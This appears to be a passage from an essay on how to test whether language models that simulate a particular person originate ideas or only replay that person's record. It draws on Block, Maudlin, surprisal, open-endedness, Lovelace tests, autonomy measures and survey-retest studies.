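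Block answers that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is disputing the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The paired test still works in practice, because a tester only has to judge models that can be built, and no developer can store a reply to every question. A person model that responds fittingly to a wide range of unforeseen changes must therefore be working out its replies from something much smaller than a table of them.

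Changing the questions cannot prove that a model isn't replaying a recording, because no tester can ask every question. A developer who has seen two hundred pairs of questions in advance needs to store only four hundred answers. Testers should therefore write new pairs for each test and keep them secret until the model has answered.

Ruling out a table also leaves other ways to pass. Block describes a man who looks like a genius because he plays two chess grandmasters at once, but he is copying each one's moves against the other. If one grandmaster changed a move, the man's reply would change to suit it, and he would need no stored games. A person model that forwarded difficult questions to a hidden human operator would do just as well in a paired test.

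Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition of intelligence could exclude the table by requiring sensible replies without this explosion in size. Block replied that the amendment concedes his point, since it sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later response to Block, argues instead that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner process. If that is right, behaviour might be enough to expose the machine. But it is hard to see which question would expose it, because Block stipulates that the programmers have anticipated them all.

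### Between a table and a reasoner

Unlike Block's machine, a language model does not store a separate reply to every question. Its weights could not hold them all, and it answers questions that nobody has written before. But it may still interpolate, which means filling in a new case from similar cases on either side, as one might estimate the temperature at noon from readings at eleven and one. The base model's training text contains a great deal of advice about lending to people in trouble. The model of Ines could offer money when a dangerous lender appears and hold back when the landlord is patient simply because that is what such advice usually recommends.

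Another experiment by Déletang and colleagues suggests how a tester might look for this. They trained one agent to collect a reward that was always in the southern quarter of a room, then moved the reward elsewhere. They trained a second agent with rewards all over the room.

| Where the reward lay | Trained in the south only | Trained everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| South | 0.986 | 0.988 |
| West | 0.711 | 0.988 |
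| East | 0.507 | 0.987 |
| North | 0.230 | 0.985 |

The numbers are the probabilities that each agent collected the reward. What the narrowly trained agent had learned carried over to new places, but less well as the distance increased. A tester could similarly move the questions to "Ines" away from familiar subjects, from rent money to a half-share in a fishing boat, and then to a vote on how an island should ration its last fuel. If her answers stop reflecting the relevant differences, the model was probably relying on similar cases. Steady success is harder to interpret, because the tester rarely knows what the base model's training text contained. It may include many novels with situations like the island vote, even if Ines's archive has none.

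There is no sharp line between interpolating and reasoning, since people also settle new cases by comparing them with old ones. Whether a simulated person originates something new depends more on whose reasoning produced it. Block imagines a robot whose computer holds a full description of your psychology. When someone asks for your favourite philosopher, the computer works out that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. This device needs no gigantic table and would pass any paired test. Block suspects that it simulates your thinking without thinking itself, though he admits that his argument is incomplete. If a base model works like an author, as Marks and colleagues suggest, it is in a similar position. It may reason very well about what Ines would say, but that reasoning would not obviously be hers.

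From outside, none of these systems need differ. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, state this formally. Let *b*ₓ(*w*) be the output of a system that starts in state *x* and receives the series of inputs *w*. If only inputs and outputs count, two states *x* and *y* are the same whenever

*b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every possible *w*

A complete lookup table can meet this condition as well as any reasoner. Kanai and Ma therefore propose also comparing how systems respond to internal changes. For the model of Ines, a tester with access to the network might suppress whatever represents the danger from the lender, leave the question unchanged, and see whether the offer of a loan disappears.

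### Do unused alternatives matter?

A paired test assumes that a system's response to one question is evidence of how it produces its answer to another. Two thought experiments about consciousness challenge that assumption.

In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) describes Klara, a clockwork computer whose program supposedly produces a toothache. Klara stores data in a row of water troughs, where a full trough means 1 and an empty one 0. Somebody notes every step of one run and builds a much simpler machine, an arm that travels along the troughs and fills or empties each one just as Klara did. The arm is a recording, and it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained.

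Maudlin then adds the missing alternatives. A spare copy of Klara stands beside each trough, set to the right point in the program and held there by a block of wood in its gears. If the water level differs from the recorded one, a float pulls the block away and that copy takes over from the arm. The whole machine, which he calls Olympia, now responds correctly to any starting data. But when the troughs start as they did in the original run, no float moves, the spare Klaras stay still, and the arm does everything.

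Anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough for consciousness has to say that Olympia has a toothache but that the arm alone, which merely repeats fixed steps, does not. Yet the same physical activity takes place in both cases. Maudlin makes this harder to accept by hanging a thin piece of metal between the gears of each spare Klara, so that she would jam again if a float freed her. The metal touches nothing during the run, but it removes the alternatives and so, on this view, the toothache. He concludes that no program is sufficient for consciousness.

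Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, describe a similar puzzle using a simulated brain of five neurons. A green light makes all five fire, while red or blue light makes only one fire. They recorded each neuron's voltage under green light and played it back into the same neurons through a simulated voltage clamp, a device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current to correct any difference. When they showed a red light during the playback, the clamp made all five neurons fire as if the light were green. When they showed a green light instead, the voltages already matched the recording, so the clamp injected no current. The neurons drove one another as they had without the clamp, but the clamp would have corrected any other response.

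Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that if consciousness depends on computation, switching on the clamp could weaken or abolish an experience even though it doesn't change the brain's activity. The simulation makes the set-up concrete but cannot measure whether this would happen, so the conclusion rests on their argument.

Defenders of computation have several replies. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, ties computing to changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does it, so computing does not require idle extra structure like the spare Klaras. *Conscious Computations* argues that Maudlin misunderstands the difference between an algorithm and actual computations. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, hold that one run does not settle what a mechanism computes,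 because a mechanism is an organised space of possible runs. *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* points out that if we drop the alternatives altogether, and so require no sensitivity to inputs, rocks and pails of water can count as computing. Integrated information theory bases consciousness on a system's power to affect its own states. On this theory, possible states matter more than current activity, so the eraser could greatly reduce consciousness.

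Whether a person model generates choices is a separate question from whether it feels anything, and it is less strange for unused alternatives to matter to choice than to feeling. Reasons-responsiveness depends on those alternatives by definition, so the arm lacks it and Olympia has it. Maudlin allows that intelligence more plausibly depends on dispositions than a toothache does, but he doubts that an untouched piece of metal could turn a clever solution into a stupid one.

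His doubt points to a gap in the paired test, because a system can have a capacity without using it for a given answer. Suppose a company saves money by storing the model's replies to common questions and running the full model only for unusual ones. The tester asks about the ruinous lender and gets a stored offer of a loan. She then asks about the patient landlord, and the full model works through the case and declines. The two answers look like sensitivity to a reason. The system as a whole has that sensitivity but didn't use it to produce the offer, which was a recording.

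The test can also miss a choice that did depend on reasons. Gidon and colleagues compare their clamp with a device that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined in 1969. The device, placed in a man's brain, will force him to commit an immoral act if he changes his mind. He doesn't, so the device never acts, and Frankfurt held him responsible although he had no alternative. Suppose that a developer adds a filter to the model of Ines that replaces any offer of a loan with a refusal. When a cousin wants money for a holiday, the model refuses because the trip isn't urgent, and the filter stays idle. If the tester then changes the question so that the cousin is in danger, the model may well agree to lend, but the tester will see a second refusal and conclude that the reasons made no difference. To discover the mistake, she would have to switch off the filter or read the model's draft before the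 filter replaces it.

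## How can novelty be told from random variation?

The model of Ines, the retired bus driver, might give an answer that nobody who knew her archive would expect. The model may have derived something new, or the software may have drawn an improbable word early in the sentence. The tester can't tell which from a single answer, and needs to measure how unexpected it was and then find out whether there is any pattern behind it.

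### Measuring surprise

The usual measure of unexpectedness is surprisal, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a baseline gave to an answer:

surprisal = −log₂ *P*(answer)

A baseline is a simpler predictor, such as someone who has read the archive and forecasts what Ines will do. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit means the baseline gave the answer half the probability.

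Suppose this reader thinks there is a 90% chance that Ines will refuse to lend Tomas money, an 8% chance that she will lend it, and a 2% chance that she will do something else. A refusal has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, a loan 3.6 bits and anything else 5.6 bits. The tester should score decisions like these rather than the exact wording. Any particular twenty-word refusal is very improbable, even a dull one, because there are so many ways to say no.

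High surprisal is easy to produce without any originality. A model that behaved just as the reader forecast would average 0.54 bits per request, while one that chose between lending and refusing by coin toss would average 1.9. Raising the temperature also increases surprisal, though it changes only a sampling setting. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with four possible next words, the average surprisal, measured against the probabilities at τ = 1, is 1.2 bits per word when the software samples at τ = 0.1, 1.7 bits at τ = 1 and 2.2 bits at τ = 10.

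### Surprises that an observer can learn from

Coin tosses never get easier to predict, however many someone watches. When a person adopts a new principle, she surprises her friends at first, but they can work out the principle and predict her again. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference to define an open-ended system as one that produces a sequence of things that is, from an observer's point of view, both novel and learnable.

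The observer uses the first *t* outputs to predict a later one, number *T*. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E is the average loss over any randomness in the system.

- Novelty: for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].
- Learnability: for every *T*, and any *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

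If an observer stopped learning today, there would always be a later output that they found even harder to predict. But any given output becomes easier to predict as an observer learns from more of the outputs that came before it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows a research lab's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier papers helps the student predict the later ones.

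Television static does not meet the definition because it stops being novel. Once the observer has learned that every pattern of dots is equally likely, tomorrow's static is no harder to predict than today's. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary channels, each switch may bring something new, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence is not learnable.

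The result depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn anything from the designs, a student of aerospace engineering finds them both new and instructive, and an alien with vast knowledge of the subject understands them but finds nothing new. Likewise, an observer who has read only Ines's archive may find an idea from the person model new, while one who also knew the base model's training text would recognise it.

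The definition is too strict to use as a pass mark for person models. It requires novelty to keep rising forever, so a woman who changed her mind about lending once in twenty years would not qualify. Hughes and colleagues allow for systems that are open-ended only up to some time horizon, such as AdA, an agent that learned games in a simulated world and whose novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They also suggest a weaker form of learnability, in which the loss may occasionally rise. For a person model, novelty and learnability are more useful as two measurements than as a test to pass.

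"Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence" argued in 2024 that the foundation models of the day, including language models, were not open-ended for any observer who could model their training data, because a fixed body of data eventually stops surprising such an observer. It conceded that this argument is weaker for a model that responds to its context, since that model could in principle keep recombining ideas if something outside it checked the results. A person model with an updating memory has a context that keeps changing, so the argument does not settle whether such a model is open-ended.

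### A hundred dilemmas

To see how the two measurements work together, suppose a tester writes 100 dilemmas in which somebody asks Ines for money. The tester sorts the model's replies into "lends", "refuses" or "offers something else". Two observers read the archive and predict each reply. One never sees the model's answers, while the other sees each answer after predicting it and can learn from it.

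They observe three models. The replayer refuses nearly everyone, as Ines did. The noise source picks one of the three replies at random. The third model heard about Tomas's eviction just before the first dilemma and formed a principle from it. It now lends when refusing would make someone lose something permanently, offers another kind of help when the loss would be serious but temporary, and otherwise refuses.

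| Percentage of wrong predictions (invented) | Learning observer, dilemmas 1–20 | Dilemmas 41–60 | Dilemmas 81–100 | Archive-only observer, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Noise source | 65 | 70 | 65 | 67 |
| New principle | 60 | 25 | 10 | 62 |

The observer who relies on the archive alone can hardly tell the noise source from the model with a principle, since he mispredicts both more than 60% of the time. The learning observer can tell them apart because her errors fall only when there is something to learn. Chance can easily move the error rate by ten points in a block of twenty dilemmas, so the gap between 60% and 65% may be noise, but the fall from 60% to 10% is too large to attribute to chance.

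The tester should also give similar dilemmas to a copy of the third model saved before it was told about the eviction. If that copy's answers surprise the observers in the same way, the model already had the principle, and it probably came from the developer or the base model.

The curve can fall even when a model's rule is silly. A model that lent money to everyone whose name began with M would surprise the learning observer for a while and then become easy to predict. The curve can also stay high when there is a principle. Hughes and colleagues note that a strong Go program eventually stops being learnable for an average player, who can't work out how to use its unusual style. To tell a subtle principle from noise, the tester can put one dilemma to the same saved state many times with different random seeds. The principle should produce mostly the same decision, while the noise source will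 spread its decisions across all three options.

### New ideas and new concepts

An idea can be novel and learnable without being any good, as the silly rule about names shows. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden required creative work to be valuable as well as novel and surprising. *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) says that nobody has a clear way to measure these qualities.

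Boden also distinguished three kinds of creativity by what happens to the ideas a person already has. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as the model of Ines does when it proposes a shared car with a written rota. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an existing set of rules. Ines's maxim, "Never lend what you'll need back", allows her to lend things she won't need back, so the model might offer Tomas her old caravan to live in. Transformational creativity changes the rules so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible. Ines used to compare requests by how much of her savings they put at risk, but the model may start comparing them by whether the harm can be undone.

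Surprisal does not rank these three kinds of novelty. A bizarre combination can easily have higher surprisal than a change in the rules, because the first visible result of the change might be an ordinary loan. Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in all of history. For a person model, being new to the person is enough. For example, thousands of people have decided to care more about permanent harm than about money, but each could have reached that decision independently.

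Amornbunchornvej (2025), in *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, offers a mathematical account of when it makes sense to add a concept. He treats a mind's existing concepts as directions in a space and each experience as a vector, a list of numbers saying how far the experience extends in each direction. The part that the existing concepts cannot express is the residual. Every new direction adds a fixed cost, λ, to the length of the mind's description of the world, so a new direction *v* is worth having only if it accounts for enough of the residuals *r*:

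Σ (*r*ᵢ · *v*)² > λ

In one of his examples, the mind has a single concept, the direction (1, 0, 0), and meets the experience (1, 2, 0). The residual is (0, 2, 0), with a squared length of 4. If λ is 10, the mind should ignore this residual. If it imagines the same experience twice more, the total rises to 12, which exceeds λ, and adding the new direction becomes worthwhile. For Ines, the first number might be the money at risk and the second the permanence of the harm. One eviction would not be enough to create the new concept, but the same eviction replayed repeatedly in the model might be.

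The framework explains why noise should not produce concepts. Random failures of prediction point in many directions, so a single new concept is unlikely to account for enough of them. Its treatment of imagination is less convincing, because imagining one eviction twice more adds no evidence about evictions, and a system that followed the rule could form a concept just by imagining the same event repeatedly. Amornbunchornvej presents the result as a condition on ideal learners and does not claim that language models or people work this way.

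The idea suggests a test in which the tester writes pairs of requests that put the same sum at risk but differ in whether the harm would be permanent. A model without the new concept should treat both requests alike. If the model starts to treat them differently after hearing about Tomas, and also does so in cases about lost pets, missed operations and flooded houses, it has gained a distinction that applies beyond loans and evictions.

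### The Lovelace Tests

A different way to rule out chance is to question the system's designers. Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), complained that the Turing test had encouraged programmers to build shallow programs that trick the judges. They wanted a test that depended on what the designers themselves understood. An artificial agent passes their Lovelace Test if it meets three conditions:

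1. It produces some output.
2. The output comes from processes that the agent can repeat, and not from a fluke hardware error.
3. The designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced it.

The second condition is meant to exclude accidents, but some accidents of sampling still meet it. If the developer has saved the random seed, the model of Ines can repeat its strangest answer word for word any number of times.

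The third condition has attracted most of the criticism. Riedl reports the objection that no system could pass, because anyone able to build the agent could also explain its output, given enough time. Even a learning system would fail, since the designer could work out what data had led to the result. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, calls the test "rather abstract".

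How hard the test is for a person model to pass depends on what counts as an explanation, but neither a loose nor a strict standard separates a new idea from a replay. If it is enough to say that the archive, the training text and the seed determined the output, every answer can be explained and no model can pass. If the designer has to describe how billions of weights produced this answer rather than another, hardly any answer can be explained, and the model passes even by refusing Tomas in the usual way.

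Riedl's own version, Lovelace 2.0, removes the designer from the test. A human evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets constraints on it. Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens kidnap the boy and the girl has to save the world with help from a talking cat. The agent passes if the evaluator accepts that the result is the chosen type of work and meets the constraints. The work does not have to be better than an unskilled person could produce, and a referee can veto demands that would be unrealistic for an average human.

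To compare agents, each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another each round until the agent fails. The agent's score is the average round in which it failed, so an agent that fails three evaluators' tests in rounds 4, 6 and 8 scores 6. Riedl describes the score as the mean number of challenges passed, but the formula also counts the failed round, so this agent passed five on average.

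The elaborate constraints make it unlikely that the agent can find a finished answer to copy. They also make random output useless, because a random story will almost never contain the right boy, girl, aliens and cat. But *Creativity and Machine Learning* points out that the test needs a great many human judgements. Riedl also sets no score at which an agent counts as intelligent, though *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) treats performing at least as well as an average person as compelling evidence of intelligence.

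Riedl wrote in 2014 that no story generator could pass his Lovelace 2.0 test, in which an evaluator asks for a story that meets chosen constraints. Language models now meet such requests routinely, but their success is little evidence that they originate ideas, because the evaluator supplies the unusual elements, such as a talking cat. Satisfying ten difficult constraints shows that a person model can carry out someone else's unusual idea. The cases that matter here are those in which the model proposes something unusual without being asked.

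### Measures of autonomy

Several researchers have tried to measure how far a system determines its own behaviour. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, start from the thought that an autonomous system's present state should help to predict its next state, even for someone who already knows everything that has happened around it. They measure the difference:

autonomy = *H*(next state | history of the environment) − *H*(next state | history of the environment, present state of the system)

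*H* is entropy, or average surprisal, and the vertical bar means "given". Suppose someone who has read only Tomas's messages thinks the model of Ines is equally likely to lend or refuse, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Someone who can also read the model's stored memory has 0.2 bits of uncertainty left. The model's autonomy is the difference, 0.8 bits.

Bertschinger and colleagues recommend this formula for systems that cannot influence their environment. If a system controls its environment completely, they leave the environment's history out of the calculation. A conversation falls between these extremes. What "Ines" writes affects what Tomas writes next, so an observer cannot tell which of them is responsible for a pattern in the exchange. Bertschinger and colleagues also define a causal version for cases where the analyst knows how system and environment interact, but it cannot separate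 their contributions to an effect that needs both.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, has a similar measure based on forecasting errors. It compares a forecast made from the environment's past with one that also uses the system's own past:

G-autonomy = ln (error variance using the environment's past ÷ error variance using both pasts)

If the system's own past reduces the error variance from 4 to 1, its G-autonomy is the natural log of that ratio, ln 4, or about 1.4. If its past doesn't reduce the variance, its G-autonomy is 0. Seth tried the measure on a predator-prey simulation, where evolutionary adaptation increased G-autonomy.

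Both measures handle fresh noise better than surprisal does. A model that tosses a new coin for every request scores zero on both, because its past does not help predict the next toss.

Measures of autonomy handle replay much worse than random variation. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reproduce a repeating pattern, 2-1-1, that they could see only some of the time. When the agents saw the pattern less often, they had to rely more on memory, and autonomy accounted for a larger share of the information about their next state. The researchers then changed the pattern to 2-2-2. Most agents copied the new pattern perfectly while it was visible but went back to 2-1-1 whenever it disappeared, so what the measure counted as autonomy was largely memory of the old pattern.

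One could try to remove such memories by accounting for more of the past. In *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, Albantakis (2021) measured small networks that had evolved to follow a path. Networks whose task required memory had about 1 bit of autonomy, and the others had almost none. She suspects this bit might vanish if the calculation covered a longer history of what the networks had sensed, because their memories came from the environment. With a long enough history, the measure may capture only random noise inside the system.

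Anyone testing a person model must therefore decide whether the archive counts as part of the environment's history, and either choice causes a problem. If it doesn't count, a model that perfectly replays Ines scores as autonomous, because its output depends on her emails and not on Tomas's messages. If it does count, along with every message the model has ever received, the test can measure only the lasting effects of past random draws, such as a coin toss from last week that still determines what the model does.

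The measures also depend on what else is in the system. Barrett, Barnett and Seth (2010), in *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance*, point out that an autonomous element no longer appears autonomous once it has a duplicate, because the duplicate's past predicts it just as well as its own. A company that ran a synchronised backup of "Ines" could therefore reduce her measured autonomy to zero without changing her behaviour. Barrett and colleagues address this by measuring groups of elements together. Albantakis raises a more basic problem for any behavioural test. Two systems can behave identically but differ widely in autonomy when the analyst measures it by intervening on their internal parts.

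### Whose idea was it?

None of these measures shows where a person model's new ideas come from. An idea that is absent from Ines's archive, fits her situation and recurs every time the tester asks may still have come from the base model's knowledge of other people, as in Annoni and colleagues' example of Parfit's photography.

To trace an idea to its source, the tester can ask the same question, in the same words, of versions of the system that each lack one possible source. All versions should run at the same temperature and answer many times.

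One control leaves out the persona, so that the answer can come only from the base model and the question. But developers usually train language models further to be helpful assistants, and without a persona the model will probably answer as one. This control therefore shows what the assistant would suggest, which may differ from what most people would say.

Another version has a stranger's persona, preferably a different one in each run. It shows what the base model does when it plays some particular person. Researchers who measure accuracy make a similar swap when they score one person's model against another person's answers.

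A third version uses only search software, which returns the most relevant passages from Ines's archived emails, with nothing added by a language model. An idea that appears in those passages is a replay. This control can't detect an idea that combines two emails, so the tester might also ask a few people to read the archive and list what Ines could have put together from it.

The next table gives invented results for Tomas's request for money to buy a car, with 100 runs of each version. Other answers make up the rest of each column.

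| Answer (invented numbers) | Model of Ines | No persona | Strangers' personas | Archive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses, as in her emails | 45 | 4 | 6 | 90 |
| Suggests a shared car and a rota | 30 | 34 | 28 | 0 |
| Offers to coach him for a bus driver's licence, so that he can earn the price | 20 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Tells him to buy a boat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The tester can compare these columns using surprisal. For each answer, she takes the control that produced it most often and calculates

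log₂ (share of runs in the full model ÷ share of runs in that control)

which is the answer's surprisal under the control minus its surprisal under the full model. The refusal gets −1 bit, because the archive alone produces it twice as often. The shared car gets −0.2 bits, so the base model would have suggested it to anyone. The boat gets 0. It is a surprising answer, but it is equally surprising from every version that has a language model, as one would expect of noise. Only the offer of coaching has a clearly positive score, 3.3 bits.

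An answer that never appears in 100 runs could still have a probability of up to about 3%, so it takes many more runs to show that a control does not produce a rare idea.

The result also depends on which strangers the tester chose. If she replaces them with other retired bus drivers and 18 of 100 runs now offer coaching, the score for that answer falls to 0.15 bits. The idea is then typical of bus drivers in general, or of the base model's picture of them. The tester should therefore include strangers who resemble Ines in age, work and family, because random strangers will make almost anything connected with her job look original. Running Ines's archive on a different company's base model would also help. If the offer appears there too, it doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, though both models may have been trained on much of the same text.

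An idea that survives all these comparisons needed both the archive and the base model. But the comparisons don't show whether "Ines" had the idea or the base model supplied it for her, as a novelist does for a character. The idea would be closer to new origin if there were evidence that it depended on the model's own history. Suppose the offer of coaching disappears when the tester deletes the conversation about Tomas's eviction. The tester must then give the same story to the strangers' personas and to the version with no persona. If they also offer to coach him, his message was enough to prompt the idea in almost anyone.

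## How much do people repeat themselves, and how much of that do models capture?

Living people repeat themselves a great deal, so predictable, repeated answers are weak evidence that a person model is only a recording. People also sometimes give different answers to the same question for no particular reason. A test has to allow for both habits, because a model's failure to meet a standard of originality proves little if most people would fail it too.

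### How far people repeat their own answers

Researchers measure how much people repeat themselves by asking them the same questions twice, close enough together that few will have changed their minds. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, retested 1,052 American adults after about two weeks on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of attitudes to politics, religion, family and other subjects. The participants chose the same answer 79.5% of the time. Random guesses would have matched their first answers 35% of the time, and always choosing the group's most common answer would have matched them 59.3% of the time.

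How often people repeat their earlier answers varies with the questions. Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other institutions that covered universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. After two weeks, its 54 participants agreed with their earlier answers 85.66% of the time.

The noise floor is how much a person's answers vary when they are asked the same question again and nothing relevant has changed. If the living Ines tells a survey in March that relatives should lend each other money, and in April that they shouldn't, she was probably undecided or read the question carelessly. The same switch in the model of Ines is no better evidence of a new view than hers.

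A two-week retest can't show whether people's attitudes change over the years. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used General Social Survey panels, in which the same people answered questions three times at two-year intervals. If adults keep updating their views, changes should last, so a person's second answer should predict the third better than the first does. The first and second answers should predict the third about equally well if views are settled and answers vary only temporarily around them. Across 183 items, the results fitted settled views better. Most changes did not last. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people and on high-profile public issues.

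Daily movement is even more regular. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song and colleagues (2010) calculated from mobile phone records that an ideal forecaster who knew a person's past movements could predict their next location up to 93% of the time. This upper limit is derived from the regularity of the records and applies only to where people go. Someone who keeps the same routine may still be rethinking their life.

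People can therefore be highly predictable and still be capable of originating something, so a tester shouldn't fail a person model just because most of its answers repeat the past. Evidence of originality has to come from the answers that depart from the past, and these are hard to interpret unless the model can reproduce the person's ordinary answers.

### The claim of 85%

The best-known evidence that models can do so comes from the first version of Park and colleagues' study. Software with a synthetic voice interviewed each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. With the transcript as its persona, a language model reproduced the participant's survey answers with a reported accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a ratio and not a raw rate of agreement:

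normalised accuracy = model's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with herself two weeks later

Simulations that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex, reached about 70% on the same scale.

A 2026 revision of the study uses a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5, and adds a version that receives the participant's other survey answers as well as the interview. The researchers withheld the answer to each target question and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the first.

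| Predictor | Agreement with the person | Normalised accuracy | Progress from commonest answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Normalised accuracy makes every predictor look good, since giving all 1,052 people the same answers already scores 75%. The last column is a fairer measure of how much a model has captured about the individual. By that measure, demographic facts add almost nothing, while the interview and survey together close two thirds of the gap between that 75% baseline and 100%.

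The true retest ceiling, meaning the best score any predictor can reach, is somewhat higher than 79.5%, the rate at which people agree with themselves. Suppose Ines says yes to some question on four days out of five, at random. Two of her answers will agree with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, but a forecaster who always says "yes" will be right 80% of the time. Retest agreement is lower because both answers vary at random, whereas only one does when a forecaster predicts her usual answer.

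Park and colleagues also looked at where the correct answers came from. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and said enough to infer it for about four in ten. An inferred answer, such as that a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor, is replay just as a stated one is.

The interviews did not help predict behaviour in games played for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations given the interview and survey were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for simulations based on demographics, 0.28 for a forecast of everyone's average choice, and 0.21 for the participants' own earlier choices. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. An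 archive of letters may have the same weakness.

Several of the researchers founded or hold equity in companies that sell simulations of people. They say the study's design, data collection and first analyses took place before the companies were founded, and the revisions afterwards.

### The same people in 19 new studies

The other large test of this kind uses Twin-2K-500, a public data set that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Database Report*. It holds the answers of more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, the first models of people built from it reached an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the retest score.

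For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 of them did. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Each participant's person model, which was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the person's full record in the prompt, answered the same questions. *Science Advances* published the work in 2026.

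For each answer, Peng and colleagues calculated

accuracy = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| ÷ range of the scale

If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the model answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had models that also gave higher answers than other models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match, and 0 means no linear relationship.

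| What the model received | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Most of the accuracy doesn't depend on information about the individual. Adding hundreds of a person's answers raised accuracy by only 0.014 compared with a model given no information about the person, and the gain over a model given demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation improved more clearly, but at 0.197 it is still weak.

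Correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control as 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic model might answer 3 for both, while models with full records might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one point, but only the models with full records rank the two people correctly.

The models' answers also varied too little, with less spread than the participants' answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers of models given a person's full records differed on average by 0.252 from that person's answers, by 0.175 from those of the model given no information about the person, and by 0.132 from those of models given only demographic facts. Some of the 0.252 gap is unavoidable, because people's answers are noisy.

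Peng and colleagues call the lack of variety "insufficient individuation" and the closeness to demographic models "stereotyping". Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study, describes stereotyping as answering like an average woman instead of an individual one. The other three distortions are more specific:

- Representation bias: the models matched people with more education and higher incomes better than others, and did better with political moderates.
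- Ideological bias: they were more trusting of other people and more favourable to technology than the participants were.
- Hyper-rationality: they knew facts their subjects didn't know and chose textbook answers more often.

The last distortion had an exception. In a classic experiment on defaults, where people tend to stick with whichever option is already selected, the models showed a strong effect, but they did not in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the base model's training text probably described the classic experiment. If so, the models were repeating the published literature, and a tester who compared their answers only with the personal record would miss that source.

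### Splitting an answer into its parts

A weak match could mean that the models fail to capture people or that people's answers are too noisy to predict. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, distinguished between these explanations using the Twin-2K-500 retest, in which participants answered some questions twice, typically about four weeks apart.

The analysis begins with the item mean, the average answer people give to a question. Subtracting it from someone's answer leaves that person's deviation. Part of the deviation is stable and appears on both occasions, and the rest is noise. The stable part consists of the person's general tendency to answer higher or lower than others and a deviation specific to this question.

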